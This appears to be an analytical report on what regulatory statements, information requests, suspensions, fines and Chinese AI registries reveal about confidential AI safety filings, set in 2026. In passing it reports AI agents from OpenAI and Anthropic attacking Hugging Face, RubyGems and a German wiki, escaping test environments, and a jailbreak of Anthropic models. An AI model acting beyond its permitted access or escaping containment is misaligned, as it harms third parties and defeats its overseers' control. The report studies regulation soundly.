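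However, a foreign analyst who relied on the hearing transcript would think the threshold was much higher than it is. Bauer-Kahan said that a loss of control had to be foreseeably capable of killing or seriously injuring 50 people or doing $1 billion in damage. That is close to SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but under the enacted law, a loss of control counts if it causes even one death or injury. When she went through the requirements again with Snow, adding the size tests that decide which companies the law covers, he neither corrected her nor said which requirement the attack had failed to meet.

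Snow never said whether the portal had received anything. OpenAI, or any member of the public who had read the news, could have filed a report voluntarily. The internal-use summaries that large developers must send Cal OES could also be relevant, since one of the models in the attack was an internal prototype. Snow said that the agency "can receive" these summaries but did not say that it had. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, but those conversations might not be recorded in the portal.

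Snow's evasive answer is some evidence that confidential reports had arrived, because an official who holds such reports has a reason to change the subject, while one with an empty portal can say so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials admit to an empty portal 40% of the time and never discuss reports they do have. If an observer thought there was a 20% chance that reports had arrived, the evasion would raise it to 29%. However, Snow had just praised SB 53 to the committee, so an empty portal would have been embarrassing. If embarrassment makes officials avoid the question even when the portal is empty, the evasion is even weaker evidence.

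Other parts of his testimony suggest that the portal had received no reports. Snow said that Cal OES was still establishing procedures for responding to reports, seven months after the law took effect. An agency that had already handled several serious reports would probably have had procedures by then. This is weak evidence, because agencies often revise their procedures.

Observers could also mistake information that was already public for a leak from a confidential report. Snow told the committee that OpenAI had detected similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the attack and had not managed to fix it in time. OpenAI's employees had described this in Las Vegas five days earlier.

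Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Cal OES may share incident reports with the Legislature, so if a committee chair with a close interest in the law did not know, the agency had probably told her little. But she was also arguing that the law had "gaping holes," which gave her a reason to stress how little the state knew.

It is unclear what she doubted. She had just said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she may have meant the size tests. In that case, she was asking whether the law applied to anyone, not accusing companies of breaking it. Snow later said that after the incidents his agency, Cal OES, had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties, which suggests that the agency, at least, thought the law covered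 them.

### Brussels: what the wiki statement implied

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they planned to take, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

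It is unclear whether Regnier was hinting that OpenAI's report was thin, and news outlets interpreted his remark in three ways. TNW thought it suggested that officials were examining the report's substance rather than just noting its arrival. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) presented the remark as emphasizing how serious the event was. Euractiv called it a warning to the whole industry.

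A simpler explanation is that the spokesman was describing what the law requires in any incident report. Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted by act legal, requires companies to report "possible corrective measures" along with the incident, and the Commission had published a reporting template in November 2025. He would then have mentioned remedies whatever OpenAI had written. The timing also suited a general reminder, because the AI Office had gained its power to fine only five weeks earlier and other companies were listening.

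Suppose 30% of incident reports are thin, and a spokesman would make such a remark after 80% of thin reports and 60% of good ones. With these invented numbers, the remark raises the chance that a report is thin only from 30% to 36%. To learn more, an observer would need to know how Regnier talks about reports that satisfy the Commission, but there were no earlier cases to compare.

Later news made the "thin report" reading somewhat more plausible without confirming it. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Those documents concerned the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents, not the wiki. The finding shows that the Office was willing to judge companies' paperwork inadequate, but not that it had done so by 7 September or that Regnier had this report in mind.

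Regnier's silence about the filing date is also ambiguous. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay," and OpenAI seems to have been looking into the wiki since June. If the company had reported promptly, the Commission could have said so and looked well informed. On Friday 4 September, the Commission told Euractiv only that it was in close contact with OpenAI about the incident. On Monday, it confirmed that it had received a report. That sequence could mean the report arrived over the weekend, after the story broke.

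It would fit a spokesman who had spent the weekend finding out what his colleagues had received equally well. Regnier also had a good reason to withhold even a favorable date, because announcing it would have invited journalists to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law while officials were still looking into the matter.

It is unclear whether the report was about the wiki. Reuters said it was, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) mentioned the report in its account of the wiki investigation. But Regnier's quoted words refer only to "an incident report." Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, and linked to its earlier story about the "tick-box" remark. Reuters and Euractiv may therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the same briefing.

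If Euractiv is right, the "tick-box" remark may have been about the Hugging Face report, or a complaint that a wiki report was missing. A foreign government would treat a poor report as a sign of problems at one company, but a missing one as a sign that EU officials may not hear about such events at all.

Four days later, Regnier said more bluntly that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

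The sharper tone doesn't necessarily mean that officials had since read something alarming in a filing. Regnier was answering a journalist's question and describing powers that the Act already gave the Commission. The bad news that was already public could also explain the tone. On the same day, independent researchers published evidence of another incident, in which OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May.

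The Commission gave the kind of plain answer about RubyGems that Snow avoided giving in California. A spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had submitted no formal incident report. This shows that a regulator can know about an event and be discussing it with the company without having a report on file.

In September, the Commission confirmed that it had one report and denied having another. If it keeps answering such questions, a later refusal will stand out and be easier to interpret. But if officials notice that outsiders are drawing conclusions from their refusals, they may stop answering altogether.

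### Whether OpenAI had to report at all

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, according to Euractiv and to Bastians and Herbosch. It may have done so voluntarily, since lawyers disagree about whether the duty to report serious incidents covers models that are still in testing. The notification is therefore not proof that the attack met the EU's definition of a serious incident.

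Küsters, who thinks the Act's exemption for testing applies, adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 covers only providers whose models are already on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released.

DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, is on sale in Europe, so its provider must report serious incidents. That argument seems reasonable, but OpenAI was testing the model without its usual safety filters and released it in July, the month of the attack. A lawyer could dispute whether the system under test was the same as the product on sale, and how large a part it played in the attack.

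The Commission knows some facts that would help settle this but has not shared them. Cornelißen noted that on 11 September it declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. TNW observed that neither the Commission nor OpenAI had said whether the testing exemption might also cover the agents on the wiki. Lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach in mid-October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

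The dispute affects what outsiders can learn from the existence of a report. If the law required OpenAI to report the attack, the notification shows that the event met a legal threshold, but a voluntary report mostly shows that the company saw an advantage in reporting. OpenAI risked little by telling Brussels, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

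How OpenAI classifies an incident internally may affect whether it reports it as much as the law does. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that it had handled the Hugging Face incident as a traditional security incident but had treated the wiki incident as "misalignment," its term for models behaving in unintended ways. Security teams are used to notifying authorities after a breach, which could explain why OpenAI would report the first incident and not the second, if Euractiv's account is correct. Euractiv itself suggested that OpenAI was interpreting its duty to report fairly narrowly. Under either explanation, the lack of a report would not mean that OpenAI thought an incident was harmless.

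*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a web article of uncertain origin, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told it about incidents "bilaterally before they become public." If the quote is genuine, it suggests that the Commission learned of some incidents before the public did. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have given early notice only of its own role, because the breach was public by 16 July. According to Reuters reporting that Forlini cites, OpenAI employees began to see signs of their own agents' involvement on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI named itself on 21 July, so it could have given the Commission a few days' notice at most.

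### When the Commission did give details

Regnier had been much more specific on 11 May, before any of these incidents became public. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* reported him saying that OpenAI was "proactively offering" to give the Commission access to its new model, whereas the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026), the Commission wanted a similar arrangement for Anthropic's Mythos, partly to address security concerns.

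These remarks were easier to interpret than anything Regnier said in September. He named two companies, gave a number that Anthropic could dispute, and described a difference between the two on the same day. A general habit of praising or criticizing AI companies could not explain that difference.

He could be specific because he was not discussing a confidential filing. OpenAI had already said that European governments and cyber authorities would get access, according to Sharecast News (2026). The Commission also had a reason to praise OpenAI publicly, since this was one way to press Anthropic to open its model, which the Commission could not yet compel it to do. The remarks were therefore good evidence about the state of the negotiations but gave almost no information about the safety of either model.

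Agence Europe identified OpenAI's model as GPT-5.5, but Sharecast identified it as GPT-5.5-Cyber, a product for finding software flaws. The difference would matter to a government trying to work out what Brussels would be able to test.

Observers could also easily have inferred too much. Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of the preview version of Mythos, as Guru told the California hearing, so it would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic kept Mythos away from governments. Regnier also welcomed OpenAI's "transparency" in the same month that OpenAI's agents began posting on the German wiki. That transparency concerned access to a product OpenAI wanted to promote. The company kept quiet about the wiki until Reuters published the story.

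### How the inferences held up

The table lists the main inferences an outsider might have drawn from each statement. "Untestable" means the public record does not settle whether the inference is correct, though later disclosures could.

| Statement | What an outsider might infer | What later became public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May: OpenAI is offering model access, but the Commission has not discussed access with Anthropic | OpenAI is generally open about problems | OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before Reuters revealed it | Failed |
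| The same statement | Anthropic does not let governments test Mythos | Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of the preview version | Failed |
| 31 July: both companies told the Commission about incidents before they became public | Brussels had early warning of the Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI reportedly knew its agents were involved | Failed, except perhaps for a few days' notice of OpenAI's role |
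| 10 August: the attack "did not meet the threshold" | Cal OES thinks that no report was legally due | A Cal OES spokesperson defended the same position | Held |
| 10 August: Snow does not say whether any reports have arrived | The portal is empty, or it holds something he cannot discuss | Nothing about what the portal contains | Untestable |
| 10 August: compliance with SB 53 is "unclear" | Developers are breaking the law | No public finding either way | Untestable |
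| 7 September: the Commission has an incident report | OpenAI reported the wiki takeover | Euractiv said that OpenAI had reported Hugging Face but not the wiki | Untestable while the accounts conflict |
| 7 September: the Commission will not give the filing date | OpenAI reported late | OpenAI seems to have been looking into the wiki since June, but the filing date is still unknown | Untestable |
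| 7 September: reports are "not just a tick-box" | OpenAI's report was thin | The AI Office found documents about other incidents insufficient | Untestable |
| 11 September: the Commission can recall models | A recall is close | In mid-October, the press was reporting requests for information, not a recall | Failed, at least in the short term |
| 18 September: OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems | OpenAI broke the law | OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims of attempted hacking | Untestable, since the duty to report is in dispute |

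## What information requests, suspensions and fines showed

Formal measures take a regulator more effort than a spokesman's remark, so they should be better evidence of what it knows. Since 2023, regulators have sent AI developers written demands, opened investigations, suspended services and imposed fines. In several cases they later published their findings, so we can compare those with what an outsider would have guessed at the time. Only one measure, the EU's demand for more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, has a reported link to safety documents that the developers had submitted in confidence.

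### The first requests for information

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

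The August letters were close to the mildest formal step available. In EU competition law, a simple request is the milder of two kinds, and a company that ignores one faces no fine until the Commission follows it with a binding decision. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which a company that does not answer risks a fine only once the Commission sends a new request.

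Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv about the requests that week without naming a recipient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they had received one. Virkkunen described two sets of questions, one on safety and one on copyright. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies.

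Other coverage did not distinguish between the two. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. An analyst who read only that report would think the Commission had asked all of them about safety.

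We can infer more from the copyright requests, because Virkkunen explained how the Commission chose the recipients. It wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Anyone can check whether a company has published its summary. If a company that had published one still received a request, it probably had not answered the informal questions, a fact that neither side had disclosed. But the Commission has not named the recipients, and a company's failure to answer questions about copyright would not show whether its models were safe.

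A foreign observer could more easily misread the safety questions as a sign that the recipients had the most worrying files. Virkkunen said the Commission left some developers out because it had been in very close dialogue with them for months. On that account, the recipients were the developers that officials knew least about. Because the AI Office prefers informal dialogue, a formal request may also mean that the dialogue had stalled or never really begun.

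### How a question can expose a gap

Article 91 of the AI Act requires officials to state the purpose of an information request and specify the information they want. If they ask a developer how it keeps models under test away from the internet, its file probably lacks a convincing answer. As an invented example, suppose 30% of files have this gap, and officials ask 80% of the developers with the gap and 10% of the rest. A developer who is asked then has a 77% chance of having the gap, up from 30%. If officials ask every developer the same question, the chance stays at 30%.

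The August safety questions were closer to the second case, since the AI Office would probably have sent something similar whatever the files contained. Before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Office was expected to start with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Virkkunen had also told a member of the European Parliament that answering requests would become mandatory in August and that the Office's AI safety unit had just over 40 people. A questionnaire lets a team of that size cover many developers with little work, and the Code of Practice already deals with the topics Virkkunen listed.

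Even a question aimed at one company does not prove that officials lack the answer. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. Officials may therefore formally ask for something a company has already told them informally, because the company could otherwise change its story later with little penalty.

Outsiders also rarely see the questions. They hear an official's paraphrase, which can change even if the letter does not. In August, Virkkunen stressed the theft of models. On 9 October, according to Constantin, she told the Act's Scientific Panel that the first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She may have been describing the same letters to an audience that had spent the autumn reading about escaped agents, so the change in emphasis does not necessarily mean that officials had found a new worry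 in the files.

### Follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials eventually named some recipients. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. She said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, but did not name them. Euronews published the same two names two days later, so the press was not the only source for them. Both companies had already admitted that their models had attacked other organizations, so naming them added little to what the public knew. The full list would be more useful because it would show which advanced developers the Office had left out.

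The Euronews report that the AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient is the closest outsiders have come to learning what a regulator thought of a confidential AI safety file. No official is known to have said so publicly, and Constantin's article noted that TNW had not verified the report. By 29 October, an article in the Russian trade press, Открытые системы's *Еврокомиссия расследует «побеги» ИИ-агентов OpenAI и Anthropic из тестовых сред* (2026), had nonetheless repeated the claim.

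Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show what was wrong with the documents. They may have omitted important facts, or they may have been so frank that officials had more questions. If the Office also finds the answers to a formal request insufficient, Article 92 allows it to test the model itself. A call for outside experts in the coming months would suggest that the replies had not satisfied officials, though officials could want a test for other reasons.

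In November, the Commission described its questions to the two companies in more detail. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, in which a spokesperson listed them:

- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

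The question about the number of incidents suggests that officials did not trust their own count. This fits with what the Commission admitted in September, that it knew about the RubyGems incident but had no formal report on it. The question about monitoring reveals less about the files because it refers to reports that were already circulating.

It is unclear how many rounds of questions there were. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that dates the requests about the breaches to October, and in November Rapporteur reported a request for additional information. If the Commission asked for more after reading the companies' answers, those answers probably left some questions unanswered. But journalists in October and November may have been describing the same letter,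 in which case the later story adds no new information.

The October date would also change how we interpret the events of August. OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to the Commission in July, so they may have been among the developers it left out of the first round. In that case, the Commission probably sent them requests because of the incidents, not because it had little information on file about them.

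Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies." 界面 reported the news to readers in China within a day, in *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026).

The Commission could open proceedings without having found anything alarming in the replies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. Lawyers dispute that reading, so a formal investigation would show that the Commission was prepared to defend it, perhaps using only facts that have been public since the summer. Opening a case against only one of the two companies would be more informative. Both had similar incidents,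 publicity and requests, so a difference in their replies would be one of the likelier explanations.

### Investigations in the United States

California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, although Cal OES says OpenAI had no duty to report it. The attack was already public, so the Attorney General did not need a confidential filing to begin. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework. The frameworks are public, so the state could compare OpenAI's promises with published accounts of the attack without using a confidential filing. It could also rely on other laws, such as consumer protection law.

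If the investigation is about a missing report, the announcement indicates that California received nothing, not that it read something frightening. Opening an investigation shows at most that the Attorney General thinks some law may apply. A lawsuit would reveal more, because the state would have to specify which duty it thinks the company broke. For example, a claim that OpenAI failed to report would imply that Cal OES had no adequate report and that the Attorney General puts the reporting threshold lower than the agency does.

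The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported this in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents and safeguards. Each also requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and these last two requests suggest it has such a case in mind, in which it would want to compare what the companies told customers with what happened.

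A week earlier, the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body co-chaired by the FTC's chair, had announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents. Those notifications probably did not prompt the FTC's demands, since demands of that length usually take more than a few days to prepare, and the incidents had been in the news for months.

On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and Euronews published its story about the EU's requests. Three sets of officials were acting or in the news at once, but this does not mean that each confirmed the others' fears. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, which has little to do with agents breaking out of tests. The actions of the other two sets of officials both stem from the same well-known incidents, so they should not count as independent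 evidence.

### Suspensions over privacy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced on 31 March 2023 that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there until 28 April. The Garante acted partly because a bug on 20 March had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data in training, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and that nothing kept children out. Someone who saw only the suspension might have wrongly inferred that the regulator had discovered a hidden danger in the model.

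In its final decision, published in December 2024, the Garante upheld most of the original complaints. The earlier announcement had therefore been a good guide to the findings, mainly because it included reasons. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March breach, so one confidential filing was missing.

The Garante's action against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is more useful for interpreting the reports from Brussels. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. Two days later it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data because it considered their reply wholly insufficient. It also disclosed that the companies had declared in their reply that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

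Outsiders thus learned from the Garante's announcement that DeepSeek had privately denied that the regulator had any authority over it. Without that detail, they might have guessed that DeepSeek had been vague about its data. The AI Office reportedly used the same word, "insufficient," for OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, but with no such explanation, so we should be slow to guess why.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, also sent DeepSeek questions about its chatbot at the end of January. On 17 February, it announced that the company had accepted its recommendation to suspend new downloads, though people who already had the app could keep using it. By then, DeepSeek had appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law.

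The Commission published its findings on 24 April, and downloads resumed four days later. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed the text that users typed to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Korean officials had said in February that data was going to ByteDance, and the findings largely confirmed this. The findings did not address whether the model itself was dangerous.

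Italy banned DeepSeek's product, while South Korea negotiated a pause for the same product. The difference seems to have come from how the company treated each regulator. Someone who judged the product by the harshness of the measure would have reached different conclusions in the two countries.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States," from accessing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). That included Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the company had disabled both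 models for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The department did not explain the order, as the headline of Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, pointed out when it ended. Outsiders had several accounts of the trigger to choose from:

- Anthropic said it understood that the government believed it knew a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards, according to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026). The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.
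- RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, wrote that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon to the administration. It described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried about China's access to the model.
- Zafar linked the restrictions to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

More than one of these accounts could be true, but none attributes the suspension to a safety report that Anthropic had filed with a regulator. If RANE's account is right, a private document did play a part, but another company wrote it. Foreign analysts who took the suspension as a clue to Anthropic's own filings would have been mistaken.

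This time the EU was the foreign observer. The Commission said it was assessing the effect on European users. It also warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, as Euronews reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," Virkkunen said the next day, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She argued that the episode showed that Europe needs technological sovereignty.

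Virkkunen publicly treated the order as a judgment about foreigners and did not address whether Fable 5 was dangerous. That reading was reasonable, because the order sorted users by nationality and left Americans free to use the models. EU officials may have concluded something different in private, since public statements also serve diplomatic purposes.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. On 30 June, he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic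 to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported.

We cannot tell from this whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw, persuaded officials that the flaw was minor, or agreed to cooperate in other ways. The department has not published findings, like the Italian or Korean ones, that we could check these guesses against.

The government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, and later dropped that restriction too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* describes the measures against both companies as an attempt to keep their technology from US adversaries. The government restricted the two rival developers within weeks of each other, which makes a general policy toward models with strong hacking skills a more likely explanation than something in one company's file.

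The end of the restrictions also doesn't prove safety. A GPT-5.6 model took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI briefed the administration on the attack before announcing it, according to an unnamed source cited by the Inquirer. The administration therefore had confidential information about a serious incident, and outsiders learned of the briefing only through a leak.

| Suspension | Likely trigger | Reasons given at the time | What the authorities published later |
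|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | A data breach and wider privacy concerns | Detailed | A full decision that upheld most of the complaints |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | A reply that denied the regulator's authority | Detailed, including the gist of the reply | The order itself |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Doubts about how the app handled data | Fairly detailed | Findings on consent and data transfers |
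| United States and Anthropic, 2026 | Disputed; perhaps a jailbreak that Amazon reported | National security, without details | No findings |
| United States and OpenAI, 2026 | Probably concern about hacking skills | Little in public | No findings |

### Fines

The size of a fine is, on its own, very weak evidence of what a company did. South Korea and Italy both fined OpenAI in cases that involved the ChatGPT bug of March 2023. The Korean regulator imposed 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, in July 2023. Italy's regulator, the Garante, imposed €15 million in the decision it published in December 2024. The Italian fine was thousands of times larger, but that doesn't mean the Garante had uncovered something thousands of times worse.

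The two authorities' stated reasons explain most of the gap. South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI for reporting the leak late and said the leak had affected 687 people in the country. The Italian case was much broader. The Garante assigned €9 million to OpenAI's handling of personal data, including the lack of a legal basis for training and the lack of age checks. It assigned another €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, to OpenAI's failure to run a public information campaign the Garante had ordered. Only €320,000, about 2% of the total, was for failing to notify the Garante of the breach. Readers could not have worked out this breakdown from the total alone.

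A court in Rome annulled the Italian fine in March 2026. Courts can annul a fine over procedure or jurisdiction as well as over the facts, so the annulment alone does not show that the Garante was wrong about what happened. But an analyst who recorded the decision in a database in 2024 as an established violation would need to correct the entry. Until any court review is over, outsiders have only the regulator's side of the case.

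The Commission has not yet fined any company under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. No penalty under California's SB 53 has become public either. Researchers who study bank regulators can compare many penalties with the files behind them, but this comparison is not yet possible for frontier AI.

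When the first AI Act fine comes, the most useful detail will be which article the company broke. A breach of Article 55 would concern how the company assessed risks, protected its models or reported incidents. A breach of Article 53 could concern copyright or a missing summary of training data. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer to a request under Article 91, even if its models are safe. The maximum fine is the same in all three cases, so a foreign government could not tell from the company's name and the amount alone whether the model posed a risk to it.

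## What foreign analysts read in registries and revised rules

Regulators rarely impose fines or suspensions, but anyone can read their published lists and rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet there, has published lists of AI filings since 2022, so foreign analysts have had several years to interpret them.

### What the Cyberspace Administration publishes and keeps

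A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

Under a 2022 regulation, a company filing an algorithm must submit its name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and "content intended to be publicized," so the company proposes the text that outsiders will read. The translation is from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The list of generative AI services gives only the product, company, province, filing number and date, with no description.

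| Part of the filing | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|
| Company, product, filing number and date | Yes |
| Short description of how the algorithm works | Yes, for algorithm filings |
| Names and sources of the training data sets | No |
| Security self-assessment | No |
| List of blocked keywords and set of test questions | No, but the state publishes guidelines for writing them |
| Results of the officials' own tests | No |
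| Changes that officials asked for before accepting the filing | No |
| Applications that are pending or that the company gave up | No |

### What a blank form revealed

The CAC released its first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers, and Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. The entry for the "hot search" feature on Weibo, a social media platform, described the algorithm in terms that someone who had never seen it could have guessed. It adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient."

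Sheehan and Du, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then read the user manual that companies could download from the registry's website. Its screenshots showed parts of the form where companies' answers are never made public. On one page, companies had to name every data set used to train the model, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another, they had to upload a security self-assessment as a PDF.

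The regulator was therefore receiving much more than the public pages suggested, but less than was assumed by some observers, who thought the filing requirement gave the government direct access to the algorithms or code. Sheehan and Du found no sign of such access in the manual. The manual alone could not settle the question, because it gave the titles of two further sections, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism," without showing their pages. Other reporting supported Sheehan and Du's conclusion, which makes it more convincing.

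The manual was good evidence because it was written for companies that had to fill in the form, and a false manual would have been useless to them. But because every company gets the same form, outsiders can learn from it what kinds of information the regulator holds, but not whether a particular company's answers were alarming.

Sheehan and Du also cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Officials who do not understand a worrying filing will probably treat it as they would an unremarkable one, which makes it harder to infer a filing's contents from what the regulator does next.

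### Registration or license

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagreed about what it takes to get onto the generative AI list. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who had studied the manual, wrote that regulators were treating registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

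Readers cannot tell from the list alone, because an entry would look the same either way. Bit Wise draws on Chinese policy documents, legal commentary, and interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers described the ordinary algorithm filing as largely a formality. For generative AI products, they said, a company had to give provincial officials test accounts before launch and might have to retrain the model several times before the CAC was satisfied.

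Being on the generative AI list is therefore better evidence than being in the algorithm registry. It suggests that officials, or testers working for them, tried the product and had no objections left. Their objections were probably about political content, which everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected to be the focus of the tests. Interviewees disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents, and the procedures kept changing.

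DeepSeek's case shows how narrow this clearance is. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) named it among the services that had completed a filing by the end of March 2025. The next month, South Korea released its findings against DeepSeek over data transfers. The two authorities checked different things, so both could have been right.

A product's absence from the list is even harder to interpret. In May 2024, the technology news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45% had registered, according to Bit Wise. That leaves nearly 170 unregistered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. Companies also may not need this filing for products they sell only to other businesses. The CAC publishes no refusals, and one lawyer said it is not really possible to fail,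 because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again.

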